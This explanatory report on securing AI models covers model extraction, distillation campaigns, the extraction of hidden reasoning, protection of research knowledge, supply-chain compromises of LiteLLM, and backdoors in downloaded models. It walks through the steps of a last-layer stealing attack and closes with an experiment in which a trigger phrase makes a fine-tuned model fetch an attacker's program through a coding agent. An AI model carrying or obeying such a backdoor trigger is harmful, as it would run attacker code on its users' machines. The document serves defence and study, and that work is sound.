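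Confidential computing still protects against the far larger number of attackers who never touch the machine. An intruder who takes over the provider's management software from another country cannot insert a device into a memory slot, and neither can a remote administrator. TEE.fail also did not read the weights directly from the GPU. The memory of GPUs used for AI sits in the same package as the processor, where it is much harder to tap.

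Northmoor can reduce the remaining risk by having its key service accept only listed machines in data centres it has inspected. A signing key extracted from a server elsewhere would then be useless, and the attacker would have to tamper with one of the listed machines. Protecting the weights therefore also depends on locks, cameras and the vetting of technicians. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its roadmap because it was building more of its own.

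### Open models and misuse through the interface

These measures cannot keep a model private once its developer has published the weights. RAND notes that securing particular copies then has no further value, so it wants developers to consider the risks before they publish. After publishing, a developer would still want to stop anyone from tampering with the copy it serves to customers.

Anyone with an account can also misuse a well-protected model. A customer might jailbreak it, a criminal might use it with a stolen API key, or a competitor might train another model on its answers (distillation). In each case the weights stay on Northmoor's servers and the answers match an honest replay, so the controls on copying would not raise an alarm. Northmoor would have to depend on its classifiers, query limits and account suspensions.

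## Copying a model through its public interface

A rival that trains its own model on answers from Northmoor's model can gain some of the same abilities without breaking into anything. This case is the hardest to assign to one kind of security work, because the answers to the four questions from the first section conflict. The asset is what the weights can do. The harm is a form of disclosure, although each of the model's answers went to a customer who had asked for it. The attacker starts with an ordinary account, perhaps opened under a false name. To make the copying harder, Northmoor has to change both what its model outputs, which is secure engineering, and whom it accepts as a customer, which is company-wide security.

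Attackers have two methods, model extraction and distillation. Extraction has so far recovered small parts of a model exactly, while distillation produces a whole model that is only similar to the original. The two terms are often confused, and Uren (2026) treats them as synonyms in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*.

### Recovering the last layer

A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of the list is the model's width, *h*. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights, *W*, to give one score for each token in the vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's first Llama models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths of 4,096 to 8,192.

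In a tiny model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, the last layer might turn a hidden state (*a*, *b*) into the scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. One prompt might give 2, 3 and 5, and another 4, 1 and 5. An outsider who collects enough of these lists will notice that the third score is always the sum of the other two, so each list contains only two independent numbers. This reveals the width and most of what there is to know about the last layer. The outsider still can't tell whether the model holds *a* and *b* or holds 2*a* and 2*b* and halves them in the last layer, because the scores would be the same.

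Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this idea to commercial models.

1. The attacker sends more than *h* different prompts and records the full list of scores for each. The lists form the columns of a matrix *Q*. Each column is *W* times a hidden state, so *Q* = *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the hidden states.
2. The rank of *Q*, its number of independent columns, grows with each new prompt until it reaches *h* and then stops. Rounding errors blur this limit, so the attacker computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sharp drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.
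3. The same calculation, a singular value decomposition, splits *Q* into factors that yield *WG*, where *G* is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. This is the last layer up to a transformation. The scores cannot fully determine *G*, because a model with last layer *WG* and hidden states *G*⁻¹*H* would give exactly the same scores.

No commercial interface returned all the scores. OpenAI's gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could therefore raise four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token that was originally most likely, and work out their scores relative to that token's. At four tokens per query, covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for each prompt.

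OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try the attack on five of its models and confirmed that they had found every width exactly. The table shows their costs for four of the five.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
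| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. As one defence, Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding customers from using the bonus and the log-probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the bonus altogether would be safer, but developers have legitimate uses for it, such as restricting a model to certain words.

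The attack recovers only a small part of a model. If Northmoor's model had a width of 16,000 and a vocabulary of 131,000, its last layer would contain about 2.1 billion weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for this layer and no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, which are not linear. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), looks one layer deeper and finds that the shape of the collected data can reveal a narrow layer that the rank misses, though detecting such a layer falls far short of recovering its weights. On this evidence, extraction is a much smaller threat to Northmoor than theft of the weights file.

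### Training a rival on the answers

Distillation needs only text. A rival that wants a better coding model can write many coding tasks, collect answers from Northmoor's model (the teacher), and train its own model (the student) to answer the same way. It can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and reward the student for high grades.

The student ends up similar to the teacher but is not a copy. Many different sets of weights give much the same answers to a given set of prompts, and training finds one that suits the student's size and architecture. The student also learns only from the prompts the rival sent, so it might nearly match Northmoor's model at coding but be far worse at law.

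The student model may not learn the teacher's refusals either, because the rival collects useful answers and Northmoor's classifiers are separate programs that are not part of the student's training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, warns that a student trained on many harmless coding answers may gain skills that also help with cyberattacks.

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission. If a rival bought 16 million 1,000-token answers from Northmoor at $15 per million tokens, it would pay $240,000, whereas developing a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions.

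### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1 per cent of these exchanges.

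Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies accessed it through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A typical prompt, asking Claude to act as a careful data analyst, looked harmless alone. The campaigns became visible when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

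Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The US government made a broader accusation in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.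 They also said the companies spread requests across several providers, switched routes automatically when one was blocked, and checked the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures.

The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of accusing the government of directing it. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Moonshot had denied in July making its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

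### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide these reasoning traces from customers, partly because a trace shows abandoned approaches and corrections, which makes it more useful for training other models than the final answer. But their interfaces send an encrypted version to the customer's computer, and the customer's software returns it with the next request.

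In August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, the research programme MATS and the security company Snyk reported recovering readable traces from all three companies' models. According to *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* in The Indian Express, the companies changed their interfaces in response.

On 30 September OpenAI disclosed a campaign that peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests designed to extract reasoning. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but was not sure all the users belonged to one operation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the attempts were "not necessarily successful", and that nobody had broken the encryption or got into a database.

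Another flaw became public on 26 October. The security firm Xint had found that compaction, an OpenAI feature that shortens long conversations, could carry reasoning traces from a newer model to older ones, which then revealed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, but did not publicly describe the fix.

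OpenAI had added protections in August to stop one model from revealing another's reasoning, but they did not cover compaction. This suggests that a developer has to check every feature that handles hidden reasoning, including those built for other purposes. Xint argued that the flaw made large-scale distillation possible, but it did not report training a model on the traces, so it is unknown how much a rival would have gained.

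### How much distillation explains

The evidence that these campaigns took place is much stronger than the evidence that they explain the progress of Chinese models. The numbers of accounts and requests indicate how much the companies tried to collect, but a model trained on the responses may learn a lot or very little from them.

Distillation also can't replace most of the work of training a model. The 16 billion tokens in the example above would be 0.16 per cent of the 10 trillion that Northmoor's model is trained on. The rival would still need a capable student model, and the chips and data to train it. The copied answers could matter far more in the later, shorter stages of training, when a model learns to reason, write code and use tools. Anthropic says the three companies targeted these abilities.

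The agencies object that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data obtained by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). At the price assumed for Northmoor, however, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000, which would hardly change the total. The larger omission is what another developer spent to build the teacher model.

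Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to prove distillation by testing the finished model. The August researchers gave several open models 90 questions and the first few words of a closed model's reasoning. Kimi K3 often continued the reasoning much as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol had, while a DeepSeek model and one from the American company Thinking Machines showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers nevertheless wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, so the requests that OpenAI saw on 24 and 25 July came too late to have trained the released version, though earlier requests could have contributed.

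Even the value of hidden reasoning is uncertain. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work, one with the exact reasoning traces and the other with only what customers can see. The copy trained on the reasoning traces generally did better at cyber tasks after initial training. After further training, it did better only when both copies had the largest amount of computing power tested, as OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports.

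The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic supports US limits on chip exports to China and argues that people who don't know about distillation will mistake fast Chinese progress for proof that the limits have failed. That is a reason to be cautious about its claim that this progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but not to doubt the account counts. Distillation probably saves the accused companies time and money in developing particular abilities, but nobody outside them can say how much.

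### Who operates the defences

Engineers can limit what the interface gives out by returning text without scores, hiding reasoning traces and training the model to refuse requests for them. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, OpenAI's latest models tie each trace to the conversation that produced it and prevent older, less protected models from reading it. In OpenAI's internal tests with automated attackers, the average success rate for recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates applied to the 16,000 requests of July, the number of successes would fall from 8,640 to 32. Real attackers might find methods that the tests did not include, and these measures do not protect the ordinary answers that customers pay for.

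Engineers can also limit how many queries an account may send, but the campaigns used too many accounts for this to work alone. The July requests averaged about four per user. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach in a few weeks. Northmoor would have to apply its limits to groups of linked accounts, and finding the links is a job for fraud investigators.

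Those staff belong to company-wide security. They check customers' identities and look for signs such as shared payment methods, round-the-clock use, and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters used most often. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. At that volume, closing accounts probably makes a campaign harder to run without ending it, since resellers replace the accounts they lose. Stolen interface keys are even harder to spot because the account belongs to a real customer.

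One proposed defence needs both teams. The US agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, without telling them, to make the answers less useful for training. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. Suppose Northmoor has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are distillers. If its detector catches 90 per cent of the distillers but flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it would flag 90 distillers and 999 innocent customers. Northmoor would do better to investigate flagged accounts before altering any answers, and to suspend any it confirms are distilling.

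Some defences are beyond any single company. A campaign spread across several providers may look small to each of them, so OpenAI and Anthropic share technical indicators with other AI developers and government. In an April 2026 memo, the White House promised to warn companies about such campaigns, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Uren doubted that the plan would worry Chinese labs. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues for targeted government intervention because the companies' technical defences leave gaps in enforcement.

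## Protecting research knowledge

A rival that distils Northmoor's model gains some of its abilities without learning how Northmoor produced them. That knowledge is in the research notes, the training code and the researchers' heads. RAND calls such techniques and know-how algorithmic insights. In July 2026 it published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which it describes as the first systematic roadmap for protecting them.

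### What makes an insight hard to contain

Some insights that were once new are now public. One is the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It relates the words of a text directly to one another instead of processing them strictly in order, so chips can do much more of the work in parallel. Another is that developers with a fixed computing budget should often train a smaller model on more data. A third is that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt can change how some models handle a problem.

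An engineer could explain the core of some research insights in a sentence or two. Participants in a RAND workshop said the transformer's central idea could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other insights are much larger, such as a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. RAND found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

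Model weights are easier to confine than research knowledge because a company can keep weights only on servers, while its engineers need to know the methods they use. Limits on outbound transfer speed do little to protect a short research note, and someone who has read the note can reveal its contents without a network connection.

RAND's report on model weights considered five settings in which a company uses them, such as training and public deployment. The newer report instead considers the properties of an insight, including its size, how many staff need it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. It does not analyze insights by setting because one training recipe can exist as code, as a document and in its developers' memories, and each form is open to different attacks.

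Stolen weights are a working model, whereas a stolen research method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But that person can use the method in every model they train afterwards.

### What a stolen method is worth

RAND cites an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That works out to a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

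Suppose Northmoor's next training run will cost $50 million in computing power, and a rival's methods are a year behind. At the historical rate of progress in training methods, the rival would need about $141 million to match the result. Stealing Northmoor's methods would save the rival about $91 million on that run, and more on later runs until it would have caught up anyway.

The estimate covers the combined effect of many improvements, so a single stolen method would usually provide much less than that. A method that halved the computing power needed would equal eight months of the whole field's progress at the estimated rate. The data end in 2023, and the pace may have changed since.

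More chips can substitute for better methods. A rival with five times Northmoor's computing power could make up for being about 19 months behind. Stolen insights are therefore most useful to a developer that has skilled engineers but can't buy enough chips, a shortage that export controls are meant to create.

### Forty-four routes and five levels

RAND consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. The experts judged which attacks each grade of attacker could carry out and how well defences would work. RAND compared the two sets of ratings to find levels of protection that were too weak or too strong. It also interviewed eight experts in more depth.

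The resulting list has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the list for weights. RAND counts six as new:

- drawing information out of someone in conversation;
- learning it from former employees;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- surveillance from outside a building;
- surveillance from inside it;
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away.

Human intelligence, physical access and hard-to-reach data or networks account for 25 of the 44 routes, compared with 15 of the 38 for weights. The experts ranked human intelligence the most serious threat. They also thought amateurs could use several routes, including exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

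RAND then set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the five attacker grades. These levels supplement the ones for weights, partly because someone with a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it. A company may still choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

Most of the experts worked in security. RAND lists only one under AI research and one under AI safety, so the group was probably better at judging how secrets leak than how much protecting them would slow research.

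### One question at four levels

The framework's main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge into areas and giving people access only to the areas their work requires. It resembles least privilege, but it also covers what people say to each other.

RAND illustrates this with an imaginary company where one team has developed a recipe for training models with much less computing power. A researcher on the data team needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1 the systems are better protected, but any employee who logs in can still read the recipe. The table shows what changes at the levels above ISL1.

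| Level | How she gets her answer | What an attacker gets by taking over her account or her team's systems | New restrictions on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the recipe team's leader, who sends a summary | Her team's files and the summary | Few beyond sharing sensitive work only with those who need it |
| ISL3 | A recipe researcher writes a summary that omits the techniques and settings, and sends it through a logged channel | The cleaned summary; unusual requests for more set off an alarm | No personal devices or removable drives for research; spot checks |
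| ISL4 | Two people on the recipe team approve the request; her copy carries a unique mark, and files she derives from it inherit its restrictions | The cleaned summary; the recipe is encrypted under keys her team's systems don't hold | Travel rules, exit screening and no coding assistants hosted outside the company |
| ISL5 | An administrative office passes on the request; two recipe researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it over on a storage device | The cleaned summary; reaching the recipe takes a separate physical or human operation | No remote work on insights, tighter travel limits and possibly living on site |

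At ISL5 she doesn't even know who works on the recipe, and nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once.

The staff time required starts to matter at ISL3. If 40 Northmoor researchers each asked another team two questions a week, and each summary took an hour to write, the work would occupy two people full time. Waiting for answers could slow research more than the writing does. A summary also covers only the question asked, so the data researcher might never see the detail that would have given her a better idea. RAND acknowledges that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which makes strict separation particularly difficult.

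RAND expects ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden, ISL3 a noticeable one, and the top two levels to change how a company operates. Its experts largely agreed that strong protection is expensive but necessary against strong attackers, though they disagreed about whether it was worth the expense for a particular company.

Compartments also have to apply to AI tools. A coding assistant that can search all of Northmoor's code could reveal the recipe to someone without permission to read it. Northmoor would have to limit the assistant's access to that of the person using it.

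### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations at the company's San Francisco offices. The National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* gives the Justice Department's account. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television. The company used the room to discuss sensitive research, products and dealings with government agencies. Prosecutors allege that the engineer was not authorised to enter the room, and that a camera later filmed him checking behind the television.

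OpenAI dismissed the employee and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to the Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. This is only partly reassuring, because a recorder can capture a method explained aloud in a meeting without anyone accessing a file.

The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and a court has yet to test the allegations. On 24 November a judge ordered his release on bond, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". Prosecutors had said the week before that they were not aware of any evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. At the hearing they said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer,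 according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. An engineer may have legitimate reasons for having such material. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove "illusory". The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

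Some of RAND's experts from traditional cybersecurity had doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world had considered them essential for defending against states. If the allegations are true, the case supports taking physical security seriously, but not necessarily the most expensive kind, since soundproof walls do not stop a recorder inside the room. A ban on outside devices might have helped, and so might a camera, which OpenAI installed only after it found the recorder.

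### The employees' warnings

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that OpenAI employees had been raising security concerns with the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and in the chat program Slack.

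The shared repository's size and complexity may once have protected it by making it hard for an intruder to find anything useful. AI agents can now search that much code. The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository.

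OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain the weights or critical details of its models. One source confirmed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work, and another said that in August it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

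The employees' account and OpenAI's are compatible. The employees described the shared repository, whose security, as they described it, was close to RAND's ISL1, while OpenAI emphasised separate stores that may meet a higher level. Outsiders can't check how much valuable research each holds. Chat is harder to separate than code. In 2023 an intruder took details about GPT-4, and OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. RAND's example without compartments describes roughly the same kind of breach.

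Competition makes the problem harder to fix. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, which attracts staff and helps ideas spread. In October the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic user account records.

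### The case for openness

Much of the knowledge behind AI is already public, including the transformer and the other examples above. Rivals may discover a secret method independently within weeks, or infer it from a product. RAND gives reasoning models as an example of a concept that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. In such cases, a company gains very little by restricting its own researchers.

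This is a good argument against protecting everything, but a lead of a few months can still be valuable when methods improve as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate. Rivals also can't infer everything from a product. For instance, they can't learn about Northmoor's failed experiments by studying its model.

Secrecy can also make AI less safe. Outside researchers cannot look for flaws in a training method they have never seen, and a lab's own safety team may miss problems in restricted projects it cannot access. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models more useful and better aligned with what people want. Every developer could use it because its inventors published it.

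A company can protect some of its research and publish the rest. Northmoor, for example, could publish a way of detecting backdoors and keep its cheaper training recipe secret. This doesn't settle whether to publish methods that improve both safety and capability, as human feedback did. RAND takes no position on which insights companies should share, and calls the question of spreading general improvements "highly contested".

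Compartments can still allow some scrutiny. A company can admit named outside reviewers under the same rules as staff, and RAND's ISL2 includes protection for whistleblowers. Outside review becomes much harder at ISL5, where access may be limited to people with one country's security clearance.

The case for ISL2 is strong, because it costs little and would prevent some of the careless sharing that OpenAI's employees described. ISL3 is probably worthwhile for a few unpublished methods that greatly affect training costs. ISL5 is much harder to justify for most insights, because its buildings and staff vetting can take years to prepare, and by then rivals may have discovered the protected methods themselves.

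## Supply-chain security

Even the strictest research compartments would not protect Northmoor from a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software, hardware, data or services from outside suppliers. An attacker might alter a software package, a downloaded model or a server in transit, or break into a vendor that holds Northmoor's data. Northmoor can inspect the components it receives and limit the damage a bad one could do, but it can rarely see how suppliers made them.

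### Five hundred packages

Suppose the program that serves Northmoor's model depends on 500 packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that outsiders publish. Northmoor's engineers chose about 40 of them, and the rest are included because those 40 depend on them. If each package independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. With 250 packages, it would be about 22 per cent.

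The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one person may maintain several packages and many projects share the same build tools. If the 500 packages came in 100 groups of five that were always compromised together, the yearly chance of any compromise would be only about 9.5 per cent, but each compromise would give the attacker five packages. The average would still be one compromised package every two years.

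### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

AI software has been attacked this way before. In December 2022, someone uploaded malware with the same name as a component required by test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. People who installed those versions during a five-day period got the malware instead of the real component.

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program send requests to models from many providers through a single interface. Companies often run it as a gateway that holds their API keys for all those providers, which makes it a good target for key theft. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, the package is downloaded more than 95 million times a month.

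The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known flaws. The attackers used a stolen access token to take over Trivy's code repository, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. On 19 March they redirected Trivy's version labels to a malicious release, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes. On 24 March LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy without specifying a version. The malicious scanner copied the token LiteLLM used to publish its packages on PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python packages.

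The attackers used that token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, starting at 10:39 UTC the same day. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malware. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. One version ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. The malware also tried to spread to every machine in a victim's cluster.

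FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, describes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) how someone using the LiteLLM owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion with spam. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). ITPro's monthly figure implies about 88,000 LiteLLM downloads in an average 40 minutes, though many would be of older versions.

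In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A machine-written summary in the OECD's incident database, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), gives a similar number of organisations, along with 434,000 automated software pipelines. These numbers measure exposure, and intruders could have entered far fewer companies, because a stolen key is useless if its owner replaced it in time. Neither count separates AI developers from other users.

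Attackers also target AI developers' own packages. In May they published a malicious version of the Python package that customers of the French AI company Mistral use to access its models, as part of a campaign that hit more than 170 other packages. LiteLLM was unaffected because its software contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the package (LiteLLM, 2026). Companies can reduce their exposure to such attacks by removing dependencies they don't need.

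### The second compromise

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that after March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a private repository, signed its container images (bundles of a program with everything it needs to run), and restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop. Attackers still got past these measures in October.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports the company's findings. On 27 May, someone put a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service in a public repository. The team flagged the exposed keys, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October, four and a half months later, an attacker used it to enter the service and take a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker then used the owner's access to steal similar tokens from two engineers.

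LiteLLM had relaxed its laptop rule earlier in the week of the attack so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The build system took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm. LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. People downloaded the package about 49,000 times before PyPI quarantined it, an hour and 41 minutes after the upload. About four and a half hours after the first thefts, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon keys to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense.

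The two-person rule failed because a single intruder could reach the credentials for both approvals. The laptop rule was better protection because a copied token would not have satisfied it.

### What each defence stops

Pinning a version makes the installer fetch one exact release and ignore newer ones. In March this protected people who ran LiteLLM's official container image, whose makers had pinned its components. A company that installed the newest version once a day at a random time had about a 3 per cent chance of doing so during the 40-minute window, while one that installed it every half hour was certain to. Pinning to a label is not enough, because attackers can change what the label points to, as the Trivy attackers did. A pin should include the file's cryptographic hash, so that the installer rejects an altered file.

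Pinning software versions also keeps old flaws in place, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh previously advised dealing with vulnerabilities within hours. Northmoor could hold routine updates for a few days and install urgent security fixes as soon as it has checked them more closely. The delay works only because other people install new versions immediately and some of them notice problems.

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package in a program, including those that other packages require. After an alert, Northmoor could use it to find the affected machines in minutes and replace their keys, though the inventory doesn't block anything itself. An inventory of the finished program would have missed Trivy, which LiteLLM used only during its build.

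With signed builds, the build system issues a signed record of the source code it used and how it built the package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open framework that grades such records. Build level 1 requires only that the record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key inaccessible to the build steps that developers write. Buyers need to check the record's contents as well as its signature. The records for LiteLLM's October container image named the lookalike repository, so a program that compared that name with the real repository's would have rejected the image even though it was correctly signed.

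A reproducible build produces an identical file every time the same source is built with the same tools. An outsider can therefore rebuild a package and compare the result with the published file. Neither malicious LiteLLM release matched the public source, so this comparison would have exposed both. After March, LiteLLM ran a related check on its older releases, comparing each with the corresponding source code. Many packages do not build reproducibly, often for minor reasons such as a timestamp in the file.

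The table shows how these measures apply to both attacks, assuming that LiteLLM had provided the necessary signatures and records and that buyers had checked them.

| Measure | March release | October release | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin to an earlier version, with its hash | Blocks it | Blocks it | Flaws in the version the buyer keeps |
| Component inventory | Locates it after an alarm | Locates it after an alarm | Tools used only during building |
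| Signature of the official build system | Blocks it | Accepts it | An attacker who controls the build system |
| Comparison of the recorded source with the real one | Blocks it | Blocks the container image | Malicious code in the real source |
| Independent rebuild from public source | Exposes it | Exposes it | Malicious code in the real source |

None of these measures would catch a trusted maintainer who slips malicious code into the real source. Someone would have to read the code to find it, and a company with 500 dependencies can't read them all, so Northmoor should also limit what a bad package could reach. LiteLLM's scanner needed to read code but didn't need the publishing token, and it could not have copied the token if it had run in a separate environment.

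### Downloaded models and datasets

Northmoor trains its main model itself but might download a small open-weight model to filter training data or help its programmers. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) divides the risks of using someone else's model into those from the hosting service, the file format and the weights.

Hosting is the easiest risk to avoid, because Northmoor can run the model on its own machines without sending its data to anyone. Loading the model file can still compromise the machine, however. Pickle, an older Python format, stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, which can include running a command. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the model's numbers, with their names and dimensions. Northmoor should require a format of this kind and review any program code that comes with a model as it would a package.

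A safe file format does not protect against a backdoor in a model's weights. Reviewers cannot find such a backdoor by reading the weights, the way they might find a line of code that uploads passwords.

In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery showed how cheaply someone could exploit this. The developer slabb describes the experiment in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. The researchers took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and trained it further on a rented GPU, using a public set of 113,000 conversations in which models call tools. They taught it to respond to the phrase "bonsoir, Elliot" by fetching a program from an address they controlled. Then they connected the model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, with no safeguard in between.

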